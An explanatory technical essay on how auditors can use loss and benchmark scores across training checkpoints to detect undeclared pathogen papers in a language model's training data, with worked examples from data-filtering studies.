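# Unexplained capability jumps across training checkpoints as evidence of undeclared training data

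## What the audit tries to find out

A developer can try to keep a large language model from learning about a dangerous subject by removing texts on it, such as detailed papers on dangerous pathogens, from the training data. Outsiders have to trust that the texts were removed unless they can find a way to check. One way is to use checkpoints, the copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that the developer saves at intervals during training.

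Suppose a developer declares that it removed every document on pathogens from its training data, and gives an auditor twenty checkpoints from the run, in order. The auditor measures how well each checkpoint predicts a private collection of pathogen papers. For most of the run, the predictions improve gradually, much as they do for other scientific English. Between the fourteenth and fifteenth checkpoints they improve a great deal, while predictions of ordinary cell biology barely change. The model may have trained on pathogen papers, but sudden gains also occur in training with no hidden data. The jump is evidence of undeclared data only to the extent that the auditor can tell the two cases apart.

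### Training, loss and checkpoints

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model in batches. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He holds that the many other techniques developers use mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

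Loss is the score for these predictions. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of $N$ tokens it is the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Suppose the next token in a virology paper is "capsid", and an early checkpoint gives it probability 0.1. The loss on that token is −ln 0.1, about 2.30. If a later checkpoint gives it 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. Lower is better, and every doubling of the probability takes off the same 0.69, whether from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.001 to 0.002. (Some publications report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the loss: 10 and then 5 in this example.)

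A model's average loss per token over long texts can change very little even when the model changes a lot. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's own figures for two of its older models on data held out of training, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The gap of 0.08 means that GPT-4 gave the typical token roughly 8 per cent more probability. Few users would have confused the two models, so an auditor has to take differences of a few hundredths seriously.

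Two settings strongly affect how the loss falls during a run. The learning rate controls how far each batch moves the weights, and developers commonly lower it towards zero at the end. The data mixture is the share of each kind of text (web pages, code, books, scientific papers) in the batches, and a developer may change it partway through. Either one can change the shape of the loss curve even if the developer has declared every document.

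### The two parties and the training transcript

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define the problem formally. A Prover (the developer) wants to convince a Verifier (the auditor) that certain data produced a certain set of weights. The Prover hands over a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings needed to repeat the run, and the series of checkpoints. A good protocol would, with high probability, accept an honest transcript and reject any false one that a developer could feasibly compute. Choi and colleagues offered a set of heuristic tests, without a proof that they meet this standard.

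Repeating whole training runs is impractical because a government auditor would have to spend as much on computing as all developers combined. Even then, because of noise in the hardware, two runs of the same recipe do not produce exactly the same weights.

The practice of handing over checkpoints came from an earlier scheme, Proof-of-Learning, in which the trainer logs checkpoints along with the data used between them and a checker re-runs part of the log. *SciCheck* (2026) recounts later work showing that a cheat can build logs that pass this check with less computation than honest training takes. Researchers have since considered using such logs, or transcripts, in arms control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes re-running part of one in a data centre that both sides trust.

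A segment is the stretch of training between two successive checkpoints, and it can be large. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so each segment covered nearly half a billion tokens. A thousand research papers of 10,000 tokens each would make up about 2 per cent of a segment.

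For the pathogen audit, the auditor needs the checkpoints and the declared data from the developer, or at least a good account of which texts the data contains, in what order and in what proportions. The auditor supplies held-out hazardous text from the excluded domain, which has to stay private because a developer who had it could prepare for the test. The auditor also supplies control text from a permitted neighbouring field, to measure how much the model is improving in general, and usually a capability probe, which is a set of questions or completions on the hazardous subject.

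Until recently, outside evaluators often worked on the final checkpoint alone, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to checkpoints and training data for assessments of alignment and safeguards, on terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Information about training data had been even scarcer than access to checkpoints. In January 2026 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, could find no frontier company that appeared to have gone beyond minimal disclosure, such as a list of excluded topics and sources. An auditor can learn from such a list what the developer claims to have removed, but cannot use it to work out how fast the loss should have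 fallen.

### Why the auditor measures a subject and not a document

With a transcript in hand, an auditor can test whether the model trained on a document that the developer declared. Models overfit slightly, and for a while, to the text in their most recent batches. To measure this, Choi and colleagues take a checkpoint $W$, compute its average loss on validation documents $D_v$ that stayed out of training, and subtract its loss on the document $d$:

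$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\left[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\right] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

A high value means the checkpoint predicts $d$ better than it predicts comparable text from outside the training data. In GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the exact order of the training data, the value for a document peaked, on average, at the first checkpoint after the training segment that contained it, then slowly decayed. So an auditor who samples as little as 1 per cent of the declared documents can check whether the developer trained on them at roughly the point it claims.

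This test cannot detect undeclared documents because the auditor would need to compute the loss on them and does not have them. Choi and colleagues concede this, and when they secretly added data to a segment, their memorization test on the declared documents showed no difference. Liu and Sharma (2026) argue in *Training Witnesses* that statistical tests of this family share the problem, because evidence that a model overfitted to all the declared data in the right order does not rule out extra data.

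A more direct method is to repeat the training of a segment on the declared data and compare the result with the reported weights. This takes so much compute that it is practical for only a few segments, and the auditor still needs a way to choose them. Liu and Sharma propose another direct method, a cryptographic record that the training software writes during the run and that a checker can later query to find out whether a given text was used. The developer has to install it before training starts, so it can't help an auditor who receives checkpoints from a finished run. They also tested it only on models of at most about 2 billion weights.

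An auditor who doesn't have the hidden document can test the model on its whole subject instead. Papers on one subject share vocabulary and facts, so training on some of them improves the model's predictions of others, and the auditor needs only texts that resemble the hidden ones. One of the tools that Choi and colleagues adopted from Proof-of-Learning is a general version of this check, which looks for outliers in validation loss during the training run. The pathogen audit applies the same check to just the excluded domain.

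Loss across a subject gives the auditor less direct evidence of undeclared data than memorization of particular papers does. Strong memorization of a paper is evidence that the model trained on it, whereas a fall in loss across a subject is evidence only that the model somehow got better at that subject. The auditor still has to argue that undeclared data caused the improvement.

### The argument and its premises

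Write $L_i$ for the loss of checkpoint $i$ on the held-out hazardous text, and $E_i$ for the loss that the declared data should have produced at that point. The series of $E_i$ is the expected curve. The unexplained gain in segment $i$ is the actual fall minus the expected one:

$$U_i = (L_{i-1} - L_i) - (E_{i-1} - E_i)$$

With invented numbers: the hazardous loss falls from 2.40 to 2.31, and the auditor, going by the control text and the declared mixture, expected a fall of 0.02. The unexplained gain is 0.07, or about 7 per cent more probability on the typical token. To treat this as evidence of undeclared hazardous data, the auditor has to accept four premises:

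1. The measurement tracks knowledge of the hazardous domain, so that the lower loss reflects something the model learned about pathogens.
2. The expected curve is right, and the declared data really would have produced a fall of about 0.02.
3. The gain is larger than the noise that honest training and a finite set of test documents produce.
4. Nothing else caused it, such as a change in the learning rate or permitted documents that happen to teach the same facts.

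If all four premises hold, undeclared data on the subject is the best remaining explanation. But any one of them can be false while the others are true, so the audit has to test each separately. Moderate doubts also add up. An auditor who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, for independent reasons, is only about 66 per cent sure of all four.

A public discussion of a real loss curve in November 2026 raised questions that would be familiar to an auditor. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI had just published for 13 of its models, all measured on one fixed held-out dataset from its own codebase. Since early 2026 the loss had been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. These are separate models, not checkpoints of one run, and the text has nothing to do with pathogens. Mowshowitz,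 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he grants that the held-out dataset is small and that different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) give different scores. According to Free Press Journal's summary, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing.

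That last explanation is an innocent cause that an auditor would have to rule out. Some of this work is easier within a single run, where the tokenizer normally stays the same throughout, but the size of the test set and the range of possible causes are just as much of a problem.

### Concealment, filter failure and bad records

Even if the argument is correct and the model did train on hazardous material that the declaration omits, how that material got into the training data is a separate question.

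Choi and colleagues consider a dishonest developer that trains on data the auditor's rules forbid, deliberately declares a different dataset, and takes the risk only because it thinks it probably won't get caught. Such a developer will also adapt to any test it knows about, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks.

Hazardous documents can also get into the training data without anyone lying, because filters, the programs that scan documents and discard those they class as hazardous, miss some. Charnock and colleagues evidently expect this leakage, since they suggest that developers could share with evaluators an estimate of how much dual-use data (material with both peaceful and harmful uses) made it past the filters. Whether leaked documents count as undeclared depends on the form of the declaration. If the developer handed over the full dataset, the documents are in it and the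 auditor can search for them. If the developer only described the dataset as web text minus pathogen papers, any leaked pathogen papers fall outside the description. Leakage should also look different on the curve, at least if the developer shuffled the data well, because the leaked documents would be scattered through the whole run and would lower the hazardous loss a little everywhere rather than in one segment.

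Record-keeping errors are harder to tell from concealment. Records in this field are often poor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used training corpora and showed how ambiguous or missing metadata hinders compliance. A team could easily swap in a newer version of a scientific corpus for the last stage of training and forget to update the list. The undeclared documents would then cause a jump in one segment of the auditor's plot, just as they would if the team had hidden them on purpose.

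Whether a developer left data out of its declaration by mistake or on purpose hardly matters for biosecurity, because the model has the knowledge either way, but it matters a good deal for what the auditor should do. A developer that made a mistake can find the missing documents in its logs and correct the declaration, and it has every reason to. An auditor who finds a jump can report a mismatch between the model and the declaration, but would need a different kind of evidence to call it concealment, because the weights don't show intent.

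## Choosing the texts and questions to measure

The auditor can look for knowledge of pathogens by computing the loss on held-out papers or by asking the model questions and counting the right answers. Loss is better for detecting that something changed between two checkpoints, but questions give better evidence that the change was in what the model knows about pathogens. An audit needs both, with papers and questions chosen so that innocent changes in training are unlikely to affect the results much.

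### Loss against question scores

The score on a multiple-choice question rises only when the right option becomes more probable than every wrong one. Suppose an early checkpoint gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.40. At the next checkpoint, the right option has risen to 0.20 and the wrong one is still at 0.40. The model still answers wrongly, so its score stays the same, although the loss on the right answer has fallen by 0.69.

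Questions are nearly useless on weak models, which may fail to answer them even when trained on the relevant material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on web text after removing medical content, which they used as a safe stand-in for dangerous subjects. Medical exams gave no signal on the smaller models because even those trained on unfiltered data were too weak to answer. Loss on medical articles did separate filtered from unfiltered models, and the gap widened as the models grew. With individual medical tokens removed from its training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. With whole documents removed instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute.

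The same thing happens early in a single run. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Italian and English model whose developers tracked perplexity on fixed texts alongside MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question. It reports that early checkpoints scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Multiple-choice scores can also become uninformative late in a run. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) cites the training logs of OLMo-2, an open model, in which scores on 16 multiple-choice tasks levelled off halfway through training while perplexity kept improving.

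One partial remedy is to record the probability of the correct letter instead of only whether the model chose it. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) scores exams by the perplexity of that letter, which is one divided by its probability. A model that gives four letters equal probability scores 4, and a model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.35 scores about 2.9, even if it gives another letter a higher probability. This score changes smoothly, but the model must still have learned to answer with a letter, and practice with that format alone can improve the score.

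Measuring loss also takes little compute. Running a thousand papers of 10,000 tokens each through twenty checkpoints comes to 200 million tokens. For a model trained on 550 billion tokens, that is roughly 0.01 per cent of the training compute, because reading a token takes much less compute than training on it. Running a few hundred questions takes even less, but experts have to write and check good questions, while the papers already exist.

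Loss is an imprecise measure of what a model has learned because it averages over every token in a text. Most tokens in a virology paper are ordinary scientific English, so a model that gets better at methods sections or citation formats will predict the paper better without having learned anything about viruses.

### Scoring the words that carry the facts

Suppose 5 per cent of the tokens in the hazardous papers carry specialist facts, such as the name of a receptor or the effect of a mutation, and that hidden training data lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.40 and on the rest not at all. The average over the whole text falls by only 0.02, which an auditor could easily put down to general improvement. Scored alone, the specialist tokens show the full 0.40. (These numbers are invented, and real documents would shift the other tokens a little too.)

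Sharma and colleagues automated the selection of such words. Their program extracts about 300 key phrases from the abstracts in a field, finds sentences related to each phrase, and cuts each sentence just before a specialist term. For example, a sentence about disease spreading through highly coupled populations stops where the next word should be "metapopulation". They record how high the model ranks the missing word among all possible next tokens. They prefer ranks to probabilities because a model's overall confidence can change without the model having learned more.

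Across six models, these ranks correlated at 0.99 with ranks on 281 completions taken by hand from a deep learning textbook. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights was also trained on twelve fields in turn, starting with those least like AI research. Its ranks on AI terms followed how similar each field was to AI research, while its perplexity showed no clear relation to the reference test. That comparison is somewhat unfair to perplexity, because the reference test was itself a set of completions, which the model Claude had written around the program's own key phrases, and perplexity was measured on a different collection of papers. Still, an auditor loses nothing by scoring the specialist words separately on the same papers.

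Rathi and Radford instead marked the relevant tokens using features inside an existing model that respond to medical content. They extended each mark to neighbouring tokens, so that all of "insert the catheter" counted as medical, not just "catheter". This catches facts expressed in ordinary words, which a list of terms would miss.

Even on selected words, a few extreme tokens can dominate an average. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Beyond Data Filtering* by plotting the loss of every token after they removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. They found moderately higher losses across biology text rather than very large losses on a few tokens. An auditor can make the same plot for two neighbouring checkpoints. A gain spread over hundreds of different terms looks like learning about a subject, whereas a gain on one virus name may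 come from a single news story.

Comparisons with models from other developers need one more correction. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) lists tokenizer vocabulary among the reasons why its losses are not comparable across experiments, since a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model fewer but harder predictions. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text removes most of the difference. For a text of $N$ tokens and $B$ bytes with average loss $L$:

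$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N \times L}{B \ln 2}$$

Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a 10,000-byte extract into 2,500 tokens, and the model's loss is 2.00 nats per token. A second model's tokenizer cuts the same extract into 2,000 tokens, and its loss is 2.50. The second model looks much worse per token, but both losses come to 0.72 bits per byte.

### Collecting the hazardous papers

Most of the hazardous papers will be published work that anyone can read, so the auditor keeps private which ones it selected. This requires running the tests on machines that the developer can't monitor.

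The auditor can also choose papers by date. A paper that first appeared after the developer handed over the weights can't have been in the training data, declared or not, though the auditor should look for earlier preprints, which often contain most of the same text. If the loss on such papers falls sharply between two old checkpoints, the model must have learned something that carries over to them, since it can't have memorized them. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues recommend rebuilding tests from fresh text to prevent contamination, which is the presence of test material in the training data.

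A drawback of new papers is that older pathogen literature won't help a model predict their main findings, so the useful signal comes from the background and methods. It makes sense to also keep a set of older papers that the developer could have used. If the model improves far more on the older set than on the new one, it may have trained on some of the older papers.

### Choosing the control text

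Control text should match the hazardous text in source, length, year and everything else except subject. Rathi and Radford took their medical articles from PubMed and their biology control from bioRxiv, a preprint server, and used a language model to remove documents in the wrong category. Because the two sets differ in source as well as subject, adding a batch of permitted preprints to training could improve a model's performance on one set much more than on the other.

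A closer match already exists for pathogens. WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, has two accompanying sets of PubMed papers: 24,453 with content related to its biology questions, and 66,360 on general biology, chosen to avoid those topics. Auditors can rehearse with the hazardous set, but it is too well known to serve as the secret test because anyone who registers can download it.

It is harder to choose how close the control subject should be to the tested one. Shilov and colleagues used three test sets, with 5,000 articles from each Wikipedia subcategory: biology, neighbouring subjects (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment), and general subjects such as history. They found that training on biology also lowered the loss on the neighbouring subjects. When they filtered out only the biology articles, the model ended up with a higher loss on those subjects than the unfiltered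 model, even though more of its training was on them.

If a developer secretly adds pathogen papers, the loss on ordinary microbiology text will probably fall too, so subtracting that change as a control will remove part of the signal. Control text from history or physics avoids this but doesn't correct for a general improvement in biology. The best compromise is to use both and give more weight to the microbiology control, because its error makes a false accusation against an honest developer less likely. That error also makes a small amount of hidden data easier to miss.

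### Testing questions on models with the data removed

An auditor would want to check that scores on a question set depend on the excluded data before relying on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the most direct test of this so far. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with the same design and number of tokens, and varied only how they filtered the data. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens in an annealing phase, a late stage in which the learning rate falls towards zero and selected data gets more weight. Half of the annealing data was fresh web text. The rest was academic text, such as papers and Wikipedia, and examples of instructions and answers.

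Their simplest filter was a list of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from the hazardous WMDP papers. It discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which came to 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of annealing documents. A gentler version passed those documents to a small classifier, which rescued the ones it judged harmless. O'Brien and colleagues tried all four combinations of the two filters across the two phases. Their table of all filtering combinations gives these scores on two cleaned-up versions of WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, and on MMLU:

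| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Completion | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Term list | List and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| List and classifier | Term list | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |

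Guessing gives 25 per cent on all three tests. With the term list in both phases, the completion score fell to chance, while the multiple-choice score lost only about two fifths of its margin over chance. MMLU fell by less than two points, so the filtered model had not become worse at everything. All four filtered models scored below the unfiltered one, by at least 6 points on multiple choice and 9 on completion.

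This is good evidence that the scores respond to the excluded material, but that material included more than pathogen papers. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44 per cent of the documents the term list flagged were on target, so the filtered models also missed a lot of harmless biology. The comparison is between finished models, one trained on years' worth of pathogen literature and one trained on hardly any. An auditor hopes to detect a much smaller change, a batch of papers added between two checkpoints.

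Another of their experiments suggests that this will be hard. They trained the filtered models further on the hazardous WMDP papers, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens. The models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps, far longer than models with other kinds of safeguard. Training on a few hundred million tokens of pathogen papers might therefore change a question score only slightly, although papers mixed into pretraining at a higher learning rate could have a larger effect.

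The unfiltered model's multiple-choice score also varies slightly between tables. It is 42.97 per cent in the table above, 43.20 in a breakdown by type of question and 43.55 in a test of extra practice with the question format. A difference of about half a point is small compared with a drop of 7.6 points, but it could matter a great deal to an auditor looking for a gain of one or two points between neighbouring checkpoints.

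### The flaws in WMDP-Bio

The cleaned-up versions were necessary because a model can score well on the original WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. The benchmark has 1,273 questions with four options each, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. When they gave three language models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50 and 55 per cent.

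All three models got the same 405 questions right, or 31.81 per cent of the set. O'Brien and colleagues dropped these and kept the other 868 as a more robust multiple-choice test. The completion version, also called cloze, measures the probability of each answer separately, corrected for length, without showing the model the other options. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. This doesn't work for questions with options like "both A and C", so O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 of these from the full set and kept 1,076.

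The robust set is better than the original but still has some shortcuts. Llama 3.3, the best of the three guessers, got 54.67 per cent of the full set right, or about 696 questions. Removing the 405 questions excluded from the robust set leaves about 291 correct answers out of 868, so it could still answer about 34 per cent of the robust set without reading the questions. The filtered models scored between 34 and 37 per cent on that set. Much of their remaining score above chance may therefore come from skill at guessing, which would explain why the completion scores fell so much further.

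Oddly, filtering lowered scores most on the shortcut questions. The term list cut the score on the 405 shortcut questions from 73.33 to 49.14 per cent, and on the robust ones from 43.20 to 34.68 per cent. A model that has read about viruses can probably recognize which of four statements is true without seeing the question. Scores on shortcut questions do carry information about hazardous data, but an auditor can't separate it from everything else that affects them.

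WMDP-Bio has also become too easy for strong models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78 to 86 per cent for four open models on the full set. The questions have been public since March 2024, so copies may well be in the training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such contamination can make models look more capable than they are.

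### Newer tests of pathogen knowledge

The most promising replacements come from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Its *2025 in Review* describes its flagship public test, the Virology Capabilities Test, and several private tests, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The virology and pathogen tests both had new releases in July 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the 107 of 279 virology questions that need no images, and 100 text questions on practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, such as influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses.

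The pathogen test looks like the better fit for this audit. The virology test is about troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that troubleshooting draws on knowledge researchers pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations, not from textbooks, so a model trained on hidden papers might gain little on this test. The virology test also leaves out general molecular and cell biology. The molecular biology test covers basic laboratory techniques, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), so it could serve as the matching control.

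With only about 100 questions, each answer is worth a full percentage point, which is coarse for comparing checkpoints. The questions may also be too hard for half-trained checkpoints, which may score near chance, and too easy for the leading models, which SecureBio reports have already passed its human-expert baselines. Refusals can distort the scores too. In one evaluation, two models refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions on SecureBio's pathogen and molecular biology tests, and SecureBio had to correct for this before comparing them with other models. Pretraining checkpoints have usually not been trained to refuse, so this problem arises mainly if the developer hands over later versions.

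An auditor could also write new questions from the private papers. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a multiple-choice question for each of 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous WMDP set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models in their study did well when given the abstract. The auditor could ask each question both with and without the abstract. If a checkpoint fails even with the abstract, its low score without the abstract doesn't show whether it learned the material in training.

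### Which measure should lead

The auditor should start with loss, because it works at every checkpoint and can show small gains. The main measure should compare the loss on specialist words in the private papers with the loss on the same kind of words in the close control text. When the gap between the two jumps, the auditor moves on to the questions, starting with completions, because scores on these were closest to chance when O'Brien and colleagues removed the data.

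Agreement between the two measures matters because different things can distort them. A batch of permitted papers in the same journal style can lower the loss without teaching the model any new answers. Practice with multiple-choice questions, or a leaked copy of the test, can raise the score while barely changing the loss on pathogen papers. Scores often rose even when O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on papers that a language model had rewritten to contain false claims about biological threats. They suspect that the text made the models better at guessing on biology-themed tests. If both measures jump in the same segment, and neither control does, these explanations become much less likely.

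Both measures can still wrongly suggest that the developer trained on the excluded papers, for instance when permitted textbooks teach the same facts. If the measures disagree, the developer may still have used the papers. When loss drops suddenly but accuracy on the questions stays near chance, the model may have learned only the style of the texts, or it may have learned facts that it can't yet use to answer correctly. The auditor would have to repeat the questions on later checkpoints to find out which.

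The auditor should fix the paper list, the word list and the main measure before opening the first checkpoint. There are so many possible combinations of papers, words and questions that an auditor who chose among them after seeing the results could almost always find one whose score jumped.

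## Predicting the curve that the declared data should produce

The auditor now knows how far the hazardous loss fell in each segment. Whether a fall is suspicious depends on the expected curve. No formula predicts the loss on pathogen papers from a list of training documents, so the auditor has to estimate the curve from the model's earlier checkpoints, its progress on permitted texts, other developers' models, or small models trained on the declared data.

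### Extrapolating from earlier checkpoints

The cheapest estimate comes from fitting a smooth curve to the checkpoints so far and continuing it. Loss tends to fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so a common choice is a power law that levels off:

$$L(s) = L_\infty + A s^{-\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the number of training steps, $L_\infty$ is the level that the loss approaches, and $A$ and $\alpha$ determine how far the loss is above that level and how fast it falls toward it.

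*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) fits this curve in a setting close to the pathogen audit. Protein language models predict missing amino acids in a protein much as text models predict words. Maiwald and colleagues trained these models with and without viral proteins in the data. They trained for 150,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 25,000, and extrapolated the curves to 500,000. They call the extrapolation only indicative because the fit ignores the learning rate, which fell by only about a quarter from its peak in their runs. If a developer reduces the learning rate to zero in an annealing phase, its model's results will probably deviate further from the fitted curve.

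Developers also change their plans openly. *Skywork* (2023), the technical report on a Chinese and English model with 13 billion weights, describes a run planned to end at 2 trillion tokens. The model was still improving, so the developers continued for another trillion. Some of their data sources had run out by then, and they brought in new ones. They also stopped lowering the learning rate and held it constant. An auditor who had fitted a curve to the first 2 trillion tokens could not have allowed for either change.

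Extrapolation also misses hidden data that the developer mixes evenly through the whole run, because the fitted curve already contains its effect.

### Subtracting the improvement on control text

A change in the learning rate affects pathogen papers and ordinary microbiology papers alike, so the auditor can use the control text to estimate how much of the improvement is general. One simple way to write this is

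$$U_i = \Delta H_i - \beta\,\Delta C_i$$

where $\Delta H_i$ is the fall in hazardous loss in segment $i$, $\Delta C_i$ is the fall in control loss, and $\beta$ is the amount by which the hazardous loss normally falls when the control loss falls by one. The product $\beta\,\Delta C_i$ takes the place of the expected fall in the earlier definition of the unexplained gain.

The auditor estimates $\beta$ from earlier segments, for instance by least squares:

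$$\beta = \frac{\sum_j \Delta H_j\,\Delta C_j}{\sum_j \Delta C_j^2}$$

In an invented example, the control loss fell by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 over three earlier segments, and the hazardous loss fell by 0.11, 0.06 and 0.03, which gives a $\beta$ of about 1.1. In the next segment, the control loss falls by 0.02 and the hazardous loss by 0.07. The expected fall in hazardous loss is 1.1 × 0.02, or 0.022, which leaves 0.048 unexplained. This means the model gives the typical token in a pathogen paper about 5 per cent more probability than the auditor can account for.

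The method assumes that $\beta$ stays the same, but there is no strong reason why it should. If both losses follow power laws with exponents $\alpha_H$ and $\alpha_C$, then $\beta$ is the ratio of their slopes, which is proportional to $s^{\alpha_C - \alpha_H}$ and is constant only if the exponents are equal. With exponents of 0.2 for the hazardous text and 0.3 for the control text, $\beta$ would grow by about 15 per cent each time the number of steps quadrupled, for example from 1.1 to 1.26. This error of 0.16 hardly matters late in a run, because multiplying it by a fall of 0.02 in the control loss gives only 0.003. Early in a run, when the control loss may fall by 0.20 in one segment, the same error would produce a false gain of 0.03.

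The protein models test whether control data can isolate one subject. Maiwald and colleagues measured their 650-million-weight models on 253,870 held-out proteins, of which 7,668 were viral. Over the last 50,000 steps, the loss on viral proteins fell by 0.037 in the model trained on unfiltered data and by 0.010 in the model trained without viral proteins and their close relatives. On the other proteins, the two models' losses stayed within 0.006 of each other at every checkpoint, so non-viral proteins made an excellent control. Microbiology papers will probably be a weaker control for pathogen papers, because Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained on text about one subject also learns about neighbouring subjects.

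But an auditor with only the unfiltered model's checkpoints would probably have missed the extra 0.027. That model had been learning about viruses faster than its filtered twin all along, and its lead grew from 0.058 at the first checkpoint to 0.147 at the last. A $\beta$ fitted to its early segments would have included the viral data's effect, so the late segments would have looked normal. Subtracting control text can reveal a change partway through a run, but to find hidden data that was there from the start, the auditor needs a model known not to have been trained on it.

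The formula can also overstate the unexplained gain. *Skywork* trained an early checkpoint on just 1 billion tokens from its collection of science and mathematics material. The checkpoint's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 6.9 to 40.7 per cent, while its loss on ordinary English web pages worsened from 1.86 to 2.09. An auditor who used web pages as the control text would have a $\Delta C$ of −0.23. With a $\beta$ of 1.1, the formula would then predict a rise of 0.25 in the hazardous loss, so the auditor would find an unexplained gain of 0.25 even if that loss had not changed. A $\beta$ estimated while both losses were falling can't be trusted when one of them rises. The rise is still worth asking the developer about, because it suggests that the data mixture changed sharply.

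### Using freshly written text as the control

The closest control for a suspect text is new text of the same kind, written too late for the developer to have trained on it. *Skywork* used this idea in 2023 to look for models whose developers had trained them on GSM8K. The set comes in two parts, one meant for training and one for testing. The Skywork developers had GPT-4 write similar problems and computed the loss of 14 models on all three sets. A model that had seen none of the problems should find them about equally hard. Four of the models show the range of results:

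| Model | Training problems | Test problems | Problems written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 |

Qwen-14B predicted the training problems far better than the other problems, so its developer had probably trained on them or something very similar. Doing so is legitimate, but it makes comparisons with other models unfair. Aquila2-34B had a much lower loss on the test problems than on the new ones. The Skywork paper treats such a gap as a possible sign that test problems leaked, and calls this one an anomaly that deserves further study.

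Gaps of 0.5 are easy to see, but an auditor may be looking for a gap of 0.05. The six models in the comparison with no sign of training on GSM8K had losses 0.02 to 0.05 lower on GPT-4's problems than on the test problems, so GPT-4's problems were slightly easier to predict. The exact wording also affects the loss. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the perplexity of several models on three reference versions of each part of GSM8K. Converted to loss, the results for the same model differed by up to about 0.03 depending on the version. An auditor with a series of checkpoints can remove most of this error by following the same texts from one checkpoint to the next, because a text that is slightly too easy to predict will be so at every checkpoint.

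A more serious drawback of fresh text for this audit is that a model that learned virology from hidden papers will also get better at predicting virology papers written last week, so the gap between old and new papers stays small. The auditor still needs control text from a different subject.

### Borrowing the curve from other models

Investigators can use other models to estimate how well a model of a given general ability should do on pathogen papers, which they can't learn from the suspect model's own history. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) made this kind of estimate for the test scores of finished models. To detect models with inflated scores on public tests, it compared each model's score on the suspect test with its score on a similar reference test.

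The two tests may differ in difficulty, so they first ran about 20 reference models on both. They matched the best score on one test with the best on the other, the second best with the second best, and so on, and drew a smooth curve through the pairs. In symbols, if $F_D(x)$ is the share of reference models that score $x$ or less on the suspect test $D$, and $F_{ref}$ is the same for the reference test, the curve is

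$$H(x) = F_D^{-1}\left(F_{ref}(x)\right)$$

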